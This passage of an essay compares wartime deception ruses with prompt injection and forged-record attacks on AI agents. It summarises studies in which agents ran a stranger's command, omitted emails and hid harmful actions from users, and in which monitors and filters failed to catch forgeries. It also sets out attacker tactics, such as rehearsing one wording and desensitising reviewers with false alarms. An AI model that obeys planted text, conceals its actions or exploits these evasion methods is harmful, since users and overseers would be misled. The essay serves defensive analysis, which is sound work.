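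- A stranger's comment on a software project's page imitated one from a maintainer, a person with authority over the project. Agents told to apply only a maintainer's fix ran the stranger's command on the user's computer.
- The description of a proposed change to a program contained a forged record showing that the agent had already fetched and read the code, which looked harmless. The agents approved the change without reading the real code.

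The last two worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three ask the user before they run a command, but they base their explanation of the request on their misreading of the page. The user would read that a maintainer had recommended the command and would probably approve it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Nanobrowser had not replied when the researchers published.

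Choi and colleagues then measured how often six models fell for the forgeries when they simply answered questions about records, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar held. The test had 157 cases and covered two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On structured records, which included emails, calendars, file lists and comments, the forgeries' success rate ranged from 31.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. On simplified web pages, it ranged from 33.3 per cent for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100 per cent for both OpenAI models.

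Forgeries worked on GPT-5.2 in 38.8 per cent of cases even when they used dollar signs where the format requires quotation marks. Having a complete record mattered much more than correct punctuation. A forgery with every field in place worked in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of cases, against 11.8 to 20.0 per cent for one with a few loose fields.

In a second experiment, GPT-5.2 worked as an agent on a modified version of AgentDojo. The 935 planted instructions that came with the test succeeded in 0.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 49.1 per cent for the researchers' 108 forgeries.

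That gap probably exaggerates the difference between orders and forgeries. The instructions came from an existing test, and developers have had time to train their models against attacks like them, while the forgeries were new. New instructions written by people who had studied GPT-5.2 would surely have succeeded more than 0.2 per cent of the time. But the result shows that training a model to refuse orders in the text it reads does not teach it to check who wrote that text.

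### Defences against forged records

Most of the defences that the researchers added to GPT-5.2 had been built to stop planted instructions, and they did little against forgeries:

| Defence | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter that looks for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan made before the agent reads anything | 40.7% |
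| Random codes in field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model to read untrusted text | 25.0% |
| Rules restricting what the agent may do | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of where each piece of data came from | 0% |

The filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions, or 35 per cent, and none of the forged records. Planting more instructions also makes detection more likely. If an enemy plants ten and the filter has a 35 per cent chance of catching each, it has about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one, again assuming that the attempts are independent. One alert should be enough to make an army treat the whole laptop as suspect.

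The second model, which checks the agent's actions, flagged 14 of the 108 cases for human review. It gave the forged data as the reason in only one of them. Its reasons in the other 13 were unrelated and would have misdirected the reviewer. The check failed because the agent was still doing the job the user had asked for, but with false information.

Random codes work like SOE's security checks. The software adds a code to the name of each field, and the forger, who cannot know it, leaves it out or gets it wrong. When the models only answered questions about structured records, the codes cut the forgeries' success rate to between 0 and 3 per cent. In the agent test the rate was still 28.7 per cent with the codes, because many forgeries added an item to a list. When asked to total a list of payments, the agent included the entry with the wrong code. A false row in a table of fuel deliveries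 could get through in the same way.

Strict tracking stopped every forgery, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5 per cent to 36.5 per cent. An army that used it would leave most of its captured papers unread. With the random codes, the agent still completed 83.3 per cent of its ordinary tasks.

Another option was to strip punctuation from untrusted text before the model saw it. This also removed parts of web addresses and file names, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions about structured records fell from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent.

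The attackers in this study knew the format of the records, which the researchers could usually find by running the agent or reading its published code. An enemy would have more trouble learning the format of a classified system, unless it were a lightly altered commercial one, as CNN's source said the American tools were.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest recent test in which people, not programs, wrote the planted instructions. On Gray Swan's website, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The co-authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

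To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. In one successful attack, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and text planted in a marketing email got the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This closely resembles the case of the agent that omits the southern depot from fuel records.

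Success rates ran from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures leave out attacks that the agent obeyed but then disclosed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Hidden actions are the greater danger for a commander reading a summary, but disclosed actions can still do damage, such as deleting a database.

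The participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, advantages that a real planter would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for an attack in a single exchange. But the rates also include every clumsy first draft, which lowers them. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts, yet at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

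The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A planter who does not know which model the enemy uses would therefore do best to write for the strongest one he can test. One template, which presents the task as part of a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In the rerun, 16 per cent of the attacks worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

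### Old attacks and new ones

By now Claude Opus 4.5 has several success rates, all of them honestly measured:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Public competition, including failed drafts | 0.5% |
| Rerun of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's adaptive attacker, browser, no protective software | 8.0% |
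| Same attacker, with improved protective software | 1.4% |

According to Anthropic, the adaptive attacker in the last two rows is a program that tries and combines many known techniques, with 100 attempts in each environment. A fixed list of attacks cannot adapt to new defences. A developer can improve a model's score on the list by training against the same types of attack, and the score then shows how well the model resists older attacks.

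Fixed lists of attacks go out of date quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest competition of that year, in which nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct ones 5.7 per cent. The organisers saved a selection of the successful attacks as a benchmark, and most models carried out nearly all of the targeted behaviours within ten tries. By mid-2026 the Claude models resisted almost everything in that benchmark, and Anthropic replaced it with the 1,130 newer attacks. OpenAI has dropped two of its own older tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly. The models have improved a great deal, but these scores don't measure how they would do against an attacker who spent a month working on the current model.

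*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences by letting the attackers go last. In one part, people wrote planted instructions for AgentDojo tasks against ten models and five defences. Each task had a $200 prize for the shortest text that worked, which participants could take from each other by writing a shorter one. A text counted only if the agent also finished the user's own job. Dziemian and colleagues, citing this research, write that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

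Even the Gray Swan figures for Astra and Opus 5 have this limit. Competitors wrote the attacks used to test Astra no later than April, five months before its release, and had presumably never tried them on it.

### False claims and military papers

Researchers have tested agents on false content less often than on planted instructions, partly because the results are harder to score. An agent that forwards a confidential message has plainly gone wrong, but one that believes a well-made false report may have judged the evidence sensibly. A fair test has to give the agent a way to discover the truth, such as a second source that contradicts the report.

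Choi and colleagues could score their forgeries because the software had a record of who had really written each comment. They also mention a study by Zhang and colleagues, who hid invented work experience in résumés to influence AI systems that screen job applicants. This is false content in the ordinary sense, because the system treated the text as a true part of the résumé. Tracebit's forged security report is a third example.

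None of these tests used captured papers or intelligence reports. The competition's scenarios came from shopping, health care, finance, home automation and software development, and Choi and colleagues used emails, calendars, shared files and code comments. In such material, a line telling the reader to do something unrelated to the task usually stands out. Captured papers are full of orders to other people, so a model might ignore a planted order as just another of these, or might find it harder to notice that the planted one was meant for it. These results do not show which is more likely. A test would be easy to build by adding a few lines to old, declassified orders.

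## What the old ruses show about AI readers, and what they do not

Without published tests on captured papers, an army has to judge the danger to its AI agents from old ruses, from text planted for civilian AI systems and from laboratory experiments. They compare as follows:

| Case | What the planter left | Kind | Reader's checks | Planter's feedback | What the reader did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
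| Haversack, 1917 | Papers pointing to Gaza | False content | One officer reportedly had doubts | Sight of a patrol taking the bag | Kept reserves from Beersheba, for several reasons | Good for the drop, weak for its effect |
| Alam el Halfa, 1942 | Map of the ground | False content | Habit of scouting routes | A prisoner's later account | Turned early towards the ridge | Good for the map, weak for its effect |
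| Mincemeat, 1943 | Letters on a corpse | False content | Comparison with other intelligence, no test of the body | Decoded messages | Reinforced Greece, but also Sicily | Strong for belief, uncertain for troop moves |
| Fortitude, 1944 | Radio traffic, agents' reports | False content | Comparison of two false sources | Decoded messages | Kept an army near Calais | Strong for belief, disputed for the radio |
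| Corona, 1943–45 | Orders to pilots | Instruction | Frequency, voice, code words | Replies on the air | Sometimes landed early | Strong for the broadcasts, weak for lives saved |
| Englandspiel, 1942–44 | Requests over captured radio sets | Instruction, false content | Security checks, whose absence London excused | Agents and arms by parachute | Sent more agents | Strong |
| Eldest Son, to 1970 | Exploding cartridges, forged papers | Sabotage, false content | Unknown | American field reports | Fired the cartridges | Mostly American |
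| Farewell, 1980s | Flawed chips, turbines and plans | Sabotage | Unknown | Unclear | Reportedly used them | One insider's account |
| Merlin, 2000 | Flawed weapon drawings | False content | Unknown | None reported | Unknown | Strong for delivery only |
| Malware, 2025–26 | Messages to AI examiners | Instruction, false content | Two models carried on in a test | None known | Unknown outside the test | Strong for the text only |
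| Cloudflare scripts, 2026 | Notices calling code safe | False content | AI checks, staff analysis | Unknown | Staff caught one script | Company tests |
| Court filings, 2026 | Hidden orders | Instruction | A judge reading on paper, a software alert | Penalties | Punished the authors | Strong |
| Decoy passwords, 2026 | Text that makes models refuse | Refusal trigger | Few reported | Immediate alert | Mostly stopped | Company tests |
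| Forged records, 2026 | False authorship or history | False content | Request for the user's approval | Immediate | Ran a stranger's command | Researchers' tests |
| Public competition, 2026 | Orders in emails and files | Instruction | The model's own resistance | Immediate | Obeyed and hid it in 0.5–8.5% of attempts | 272,000 attempts |

The wartime operations were carried out against real enemies, but each happened only once, so they can't show how often such a ruse would succeed. The experiments with AI agents measured success rates, but those agents had no intelligence staff to question what they reported.

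### Counting deceptions

Several American researchers have counted cases to get beyond famous stories. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, collected battles and campaigns from 1914 to 1968, including Third Gaza, Sicily and Normandy. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, gives the main results for 68 of them. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases in which someone tried it, and in 79 per cent of the cases the deceiver exploited what the victim already believed. The victim received some warning in every case.

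The 91 per cent is probably too high because of how Whaley found his cases. Only six were already labelled as deceptions when he came across them. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a good way to uncover forgotten ruses, but it mostly uncovers successful ones, since a ruse that surprised nobody gives a researcher no reason to look.

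The 79 per cent is how often deceivers played on the victim's beliefs. Judging whether this helped requires a comparison with ruses that went against those beliefs. The U.S. Army's 1988 deception manual draws on a larger database, in which 110 of 131 schemes, or 84 per cent, worked with the enemy's preconceptions. Surprise was more likely in those schemes than in the others.

The manual also cites *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a 1981 paper from the CIA's Office of Research and Development, which tested the effect of false alarms. Deceivers who combined them with other tricks achieved surprise 92 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for those who used no false alarms. This comparison is better evidence than a single success rate. But raising false alarms takes time, and an army with time to spare may also have prepared the rest of its attack better.

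The count most relevant to captured papers is Whaley's, which includes only ten cases in which an army obtained the enemy's detailed plans before an attack. According to Heuer, five sets of plans were fakes and five were genuine. The victims believed all five fakes and rejected four of the genuine sets. They were right in one case out of ten, whereas tossing a coin would have made them right in five on average.

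Armies are probably better at judging documents than these ten cases suggest. A commander who believed genuine plans or saw through false ones would often have been ready for the attack, so a collection of cases about surprise would tend to leave his battle out. The ten cases are good evidence that commanders sometimes reject genuine plans and believe false ones, but poor evidence of how often they do.

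### What carries over

Anyone who plants false material still has to know who will read it, and how. Montagu chose the beach for Operation Mincemeat because of one German agent. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a CIA-funded study, includes a "channel monitor" on the target's side who picks up the deceiver's signals. An AI agent may now be the channel monitor.

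Heuer warned that planners overestimate how clear their message will be, because they have discussed it at length in meetings the target did not attend. The target may overlook the clue the planners care about most and give weight to something they thought trivial. Someone trying to deceive an AI agent more often lacks technical information, such as the random button numbers that defeated the fake purchase button.

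The best-supported lesson from the general studies is that a deception works better when it fits what the target already believes. Heuer explained this with experiments on perception, in which people formed an impression quickly and then fitted new information into it, especially when the information arrived a little at a time. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, for example, American analysts compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never examined the evidence as a whole. In an extreme case from the Second World War, the British tried to expose one of their own double agents so that the Germans would trust the others more, but the Germans went on believing in him however blatantly he behaved.

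An AI agent has no career or reputation that depends on an earlier estimate, and if it can read a whole archive at once, it might avoid the mistake of 1973. But it usually starts with an analyst's request, and "find signs of an attack in the north" already contains an expectation. If the agent also reads its own earlier summaries, it may repeat an old error. An analyst who expects an attack in the north is also likely to accept the forty fuel trucks from the agent as readily as from a translator.

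Anyone who plants false information also still needs to back it up with other evidence, or at least keep other evidence from contradicting it. In 1941 the Germans tried to hide their preparations against Russia by pretending that they would invade England. Their plan, SHARK, called for eight infantry divisions to land on the south-east coast. The U.S. Army's manual lists it among failed deceptions, partly because the Germans had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats for it.

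A planter can create supporting evidence more easily on paper. He can put the forty trucks in a fuel record, a letter and a driver's diary, and an agent may report three sources. Heuer cites research showing that people are more confident in conclusions drawn from a little consistent evidence than in those drawn from more evidence with some contradictions. A false file with three matching entries may look more convincing than a true one that contains clerks' counting errors.

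Language models may also reduce the work needed to confuse an enemy. Whaley calculated that a planner who raised the number of plausible targets from three to nine would need to do at least three times the work for only a modest gain. An enemy guessing blindly would be wrong eight times in nine instead of two times in three. If a model can write the supporting papers, that gain may be worth the extra work.

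The evidence on trust in captured material is mixed. The Army's deception manual warned that people examine apparent windfalls closely and often disbelieve them. Four years later, its interrogation manual called captured documents usually truthful. Both can be right, since the deception manual describes spectacular papers and the interrogation manual ordinary ones. Whaley counted five fakes that were believed, which suggests that a careful planter can overcome this suspicion. He can shape his plans to fit what the enemy expects, which people writing genuine plans had no reason to do.

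The U.S. Army's deception manual adds that successful ruses often make the target work, either to get the evidence or to interpret it. The Germans had to press the Spanish for the Mincemeat letters, and their radio analysts had to piece together Fortitude's army from call signs. An AI agent has no obvious reason to trust a file more because somebody struggled to obtain it. The agent's human users might, particularly if soldiers had taken risks to bring back the laptop that held the file.

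### What changes

According to Daniel and colleagues, a deceiver aims to shape the target's beliefs, influence his actions and benefit from those actions. A target may believe the deception without acting as the deceiver wants. During the campaign in East Africa in 1940 and 1941, General Archibald Wavell wanted the Italians to expect an attack from the south so that they would move troops away from the north, where he meant to attack. The Italians are usually said to have believed the threat but withdrawn from the south, which strengthened the north. The U.S. Army's manual cites this as a ruse with unwanted side effects.

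A planted instruction avoids Wavell's difficulty because it specifies the action. Daniel and colleagues count a deception as failed if nobody believes it, so by their definition, getting an agent to obey a planted instruction would not strictly be deception.

They also thought that planners should judge a deception by its benefits. An attack success rate measures only whether the agent followed the planted instructions. If a note makes an agent omit the southern depot from its report, whoever planted it gains only if the commander then leaves the south weak.

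Another real change is that planted text can be hidden from people and still reach its target. Schilling could doubt the haversack papers because he saw the same words as everyone else. Secret writing is old, but its users wrote to a confederate who knew to look for it. Someone who plants hidden text for an AI agent needs only the enemy's own software to extract it.

People are also poor at noticing what is missing, so an instruction to omit something is especially useful to a deceiver. Heuer describes an experiment with "fault trees", diagrams of everything that might go wrong in a system such as a reactor. Researchers gave some experts the full diagram and others one with branches removed. The second group missed the gaps, which they should easily have recognised, and their judgements suffered.

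Testing a planted document on a copy of its reader has only rough precedents, since the experts who tried out the Merlin drawings only stood in for the Iranians. A planter who tests on the same commercial model the army uses may still not know the army's standing instructions to it, its filters or its file format. Testing also cannot show whether anyone captured the file, so it does not replace feedback.

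Feedback on a deception can be misleading. The Allies learned from decoded messages that German troops were staying in Norway in 1944, and took this as proof that Fortitude North was working. The U.S. Army's manual calls the assessment completely wrong, because Hitler regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny" and would have kept troops there anyway. A planter who sees no reaction to the southern depot could make the same mistake, since an agent that never opened the file would not react either.

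A planter can also reuse one text in many files and against many armies. In the Second World War, the British hesitated to drop their radar-confusing foil, partly because they feared the Germans would learn to use it against them. The U.S. Army's manual argues that people often exaggerate the risk of wasting such a device by revealing it, since the foil still worked decades later. Planted text may not stay effective as long, because developers can train new models to resist old tricks, whereas radar operators cannot change how foil reflects radio waves. However, an army that keeps the same model on a classified network for years would remain vulnerable to texts that newer models ignore.

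Some old methods work less well on machines. In February 1942 three German warships escaped up the English Channel while the Germans jammed British radar. The British operators dismissed the jamming as atmospheric interference because the Germans had been jamming them at the same time every day. A model that starts each task without a memory of the last one cannot get used to a signal, but the people who receive its warnings can. An enemy could plant crude instructions for weeks until those people began to ignore the false alarms, and then plant a good one.

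An AI agent without memory also recovers from a deception more easily than a human analyst does. Psychologists gave volunteers false scores for telling real suicide notes from fictitious ones, then told them the scores were meaningless. The volunteers still judged their ability by those scores. Heuer concluded that a double agent's reports can keep influencing analysts after they know he is working for the other side. An army that finds a planted file can delete it and run the AI agent again from the start, though it also has to correct every database and inform every person that the first summary reached.

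### Two hundred documents

Suppose someone plants an instruction in each of 200 captured documents, and an agent obeys 1 per cent of such instructions. On average, the agent will obey two of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

But the attempts may not be independent. If an army gives 200 translators one document each, the translators differ in training, mood and suspicion, whereas 200 copies of one model all use the same trained network. A wording that gets past one copy therefore has a good chance of getting past the others. The copies will not behave identically, because a model's output is partly random and the surrounding documents differ, but they are still much more alike than the translators.

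In an extreme case, one wording in a hundred would always work on the model and the rest would never work. The average success rate for an untested wording would still be 1 per cent.

| How the planter words 200 documents | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 different wordings | 87% | 2 |
| 10 wordings, 20 copies of each | 10% | 2 |
| One untested wording, 200 copies | 1% | 2 |
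| One wording that worked in rehearsal | Close to 100% | Close to 200 |

The first three rows have the same average success rate but very different risks. A planter who cannot rehearse should vary his wording, while one who can should find a wording that works and use it everywhere, provided his copy behaves like the army's. An army that knows only the average cannot tell which row applies to it.

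Shared weaknesses also reduce the value of a second opinion. Two independent readers who each miss a plant one time in ten will both miss it one time in a hundred, but two copies of the same model may both miss it nearly one time in ten. A different model would help, but less than one might hope, because the strongest attacks in the public competition often worked on other models too.

Planting many documents is also risky for the planter, because repetition makes a plant easier to find. If 200 of the 10,000 documents in an archive are his, a person who reads 100 at random has an 87 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. To catch it, she must see the full text, including anything hidden, and recognise the instruction. Reading the sample is perhaps two days' work for a small section, and finding one plant would be reason to suspect the rest. A single plant would turn up in that sample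 only one time in a hundred, so a planter who has rehearsed his wording might do better to use it once.

### The "Mincemeat attack"

*The Mincemeat Attack* (March 2026), by the American vendor White Cloud Security, proposes its title as a plain-English name for one kind of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in believable material so that an AI agent finds, trusts and acts on them. Its main example is ShadowLeak, a flaw in OpenAI's Deep Research agent. An attacker could send an ordinary-looking email containing invisible commands, and when the victim asked the agent to go through the inbox, the agent would collect personal data and send it to the attacker.

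The comparison between the old ruses and instructions planted for AI agents has some merit. In both, someone prepares an item for a particular reader, leaves it where that reader will look and relies on the reader's own procedures to carry it further. The old cases also show what laboratory tests seldom include, a capable enemy who studies the reader, supplies false supporting evidence and continues for years if nobody stops him.

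The Mincemeat letters, however, contained no orders to any German. Hitler made his own judgement about their contents, and it was wrong. An agent that forwards an inbox because an email contains an instruction to do so has not weighed any claim about the world. Operation Corona, which used false orders to pilots, is a closer match for the agent's case.

White Cloud Security also repeats the popular story that German troops left Sicily, when Germany reinforced it. Readers who think one planted item cleared the island of German troops will expect too much of such attacks. No evidence supports the company's statement that an agent "feels like it found the instructions".

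A second objection is that an agent that cannot act can only misinform a person, who still makes the decision. The historical comparison fits such an agent quite well, because someone must still believe its summary and decide what to do, as with the old ruses. As armies give agents more powers, the comparison gets weaker and planted text becomes more dangerous.

A final human decision is a safeguard only if the person has time to make it. If an army gives them 20 seconds, its AI agent may in effect have the power to act on its own.

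### What careful readers do

The cases give little reason to recommend general suspicion. Heuer thought that greater alertness to deception often made things worse. An analyst who doubts all the evidence falls back on his preconceptions, and if the deception was built on those, he will reject the true reports that contradict them. False alarms can also do an army serious harm, as at Mechelen. Telling an AI agent to beware of deception probably has similar limits.

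Checking provenance worked better for the Belgians at Mechelen and for the newspaper that had the ink on the Baghdad papers tested. Both checked how the item came to exist, which is harder for a planter to control than its wording. For an AI agent, this means keeping the capture tag and document number with every extract and summary, in fields that captured text cannot alter.

Whoever passes on an extract should also pass on any doubts about its source. Heuer found that people tend to accept or reject a source outright, so they tend to treat a report they judged 80 per cent reliable as if it were certain. If a conclusion depends on three such independent reports all being true, it has only a 51 per cent chance of being right. An agent can keep track of these figures more easily than a tired officer, but only if someone records the doubts.

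Corroboration helps when it comes from a source that the planter does not control. Lauwers's messages lacked his security checks, but London treated further messages from the same radio set as corroboration. Heuer recommends listing several explanations and asking what evidence would distinguish them. An analyst would expect to find the entry about the forty trucks whether the enemy was about to attack in the north or had planted the file, so he needs other evidence, such as photographs of the road, to choose between the two. Suppose the road would look empty 90 per cent of the time if the entry were false and 20 per cent if it were true. An analyst who began with even odds and then saw an empty road should put the chance of a plant at about 82 per cent.

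He should also ask what is missing. Forty trucks need drivers, guards and somewhere to park, and an attack needs ammunition as well as fuel. Heuer suggested that large intelligence questions might justify a special staff to argue the case for deception, because one analyst can rarely make the best case for both sides. An AI system could draft that argument with little effort. It should be a different model from the first reader and work from the original documents, since the first model's summary will not show what it left out.

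Separating reading from acting limits the damage when these checks fail. The agent that opens captured files does not need email, write access to databases or the ability to start other programs. It can report its findings through a form with fixed fields, such as place, date and quantity, which leave no room for a planted instruction. False content can still get through, because an invented count of forty trucks fits the form as well as a real one.

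White Cloud Security, which sells software that blocks every program not on an approved list, wants similar lists for an agent's data sources, tools and outgoing messages. Limits on tools and messages suit an army well, but a list of approved sources would shut out the captured enemy papers the army wants to read.

Separation also requires someone with the authority to stop the next step, which Marks lacked at SOE. Before approving a strike or a movement of guns based on an entry in a captured file, an officer can require one source from outside the file.
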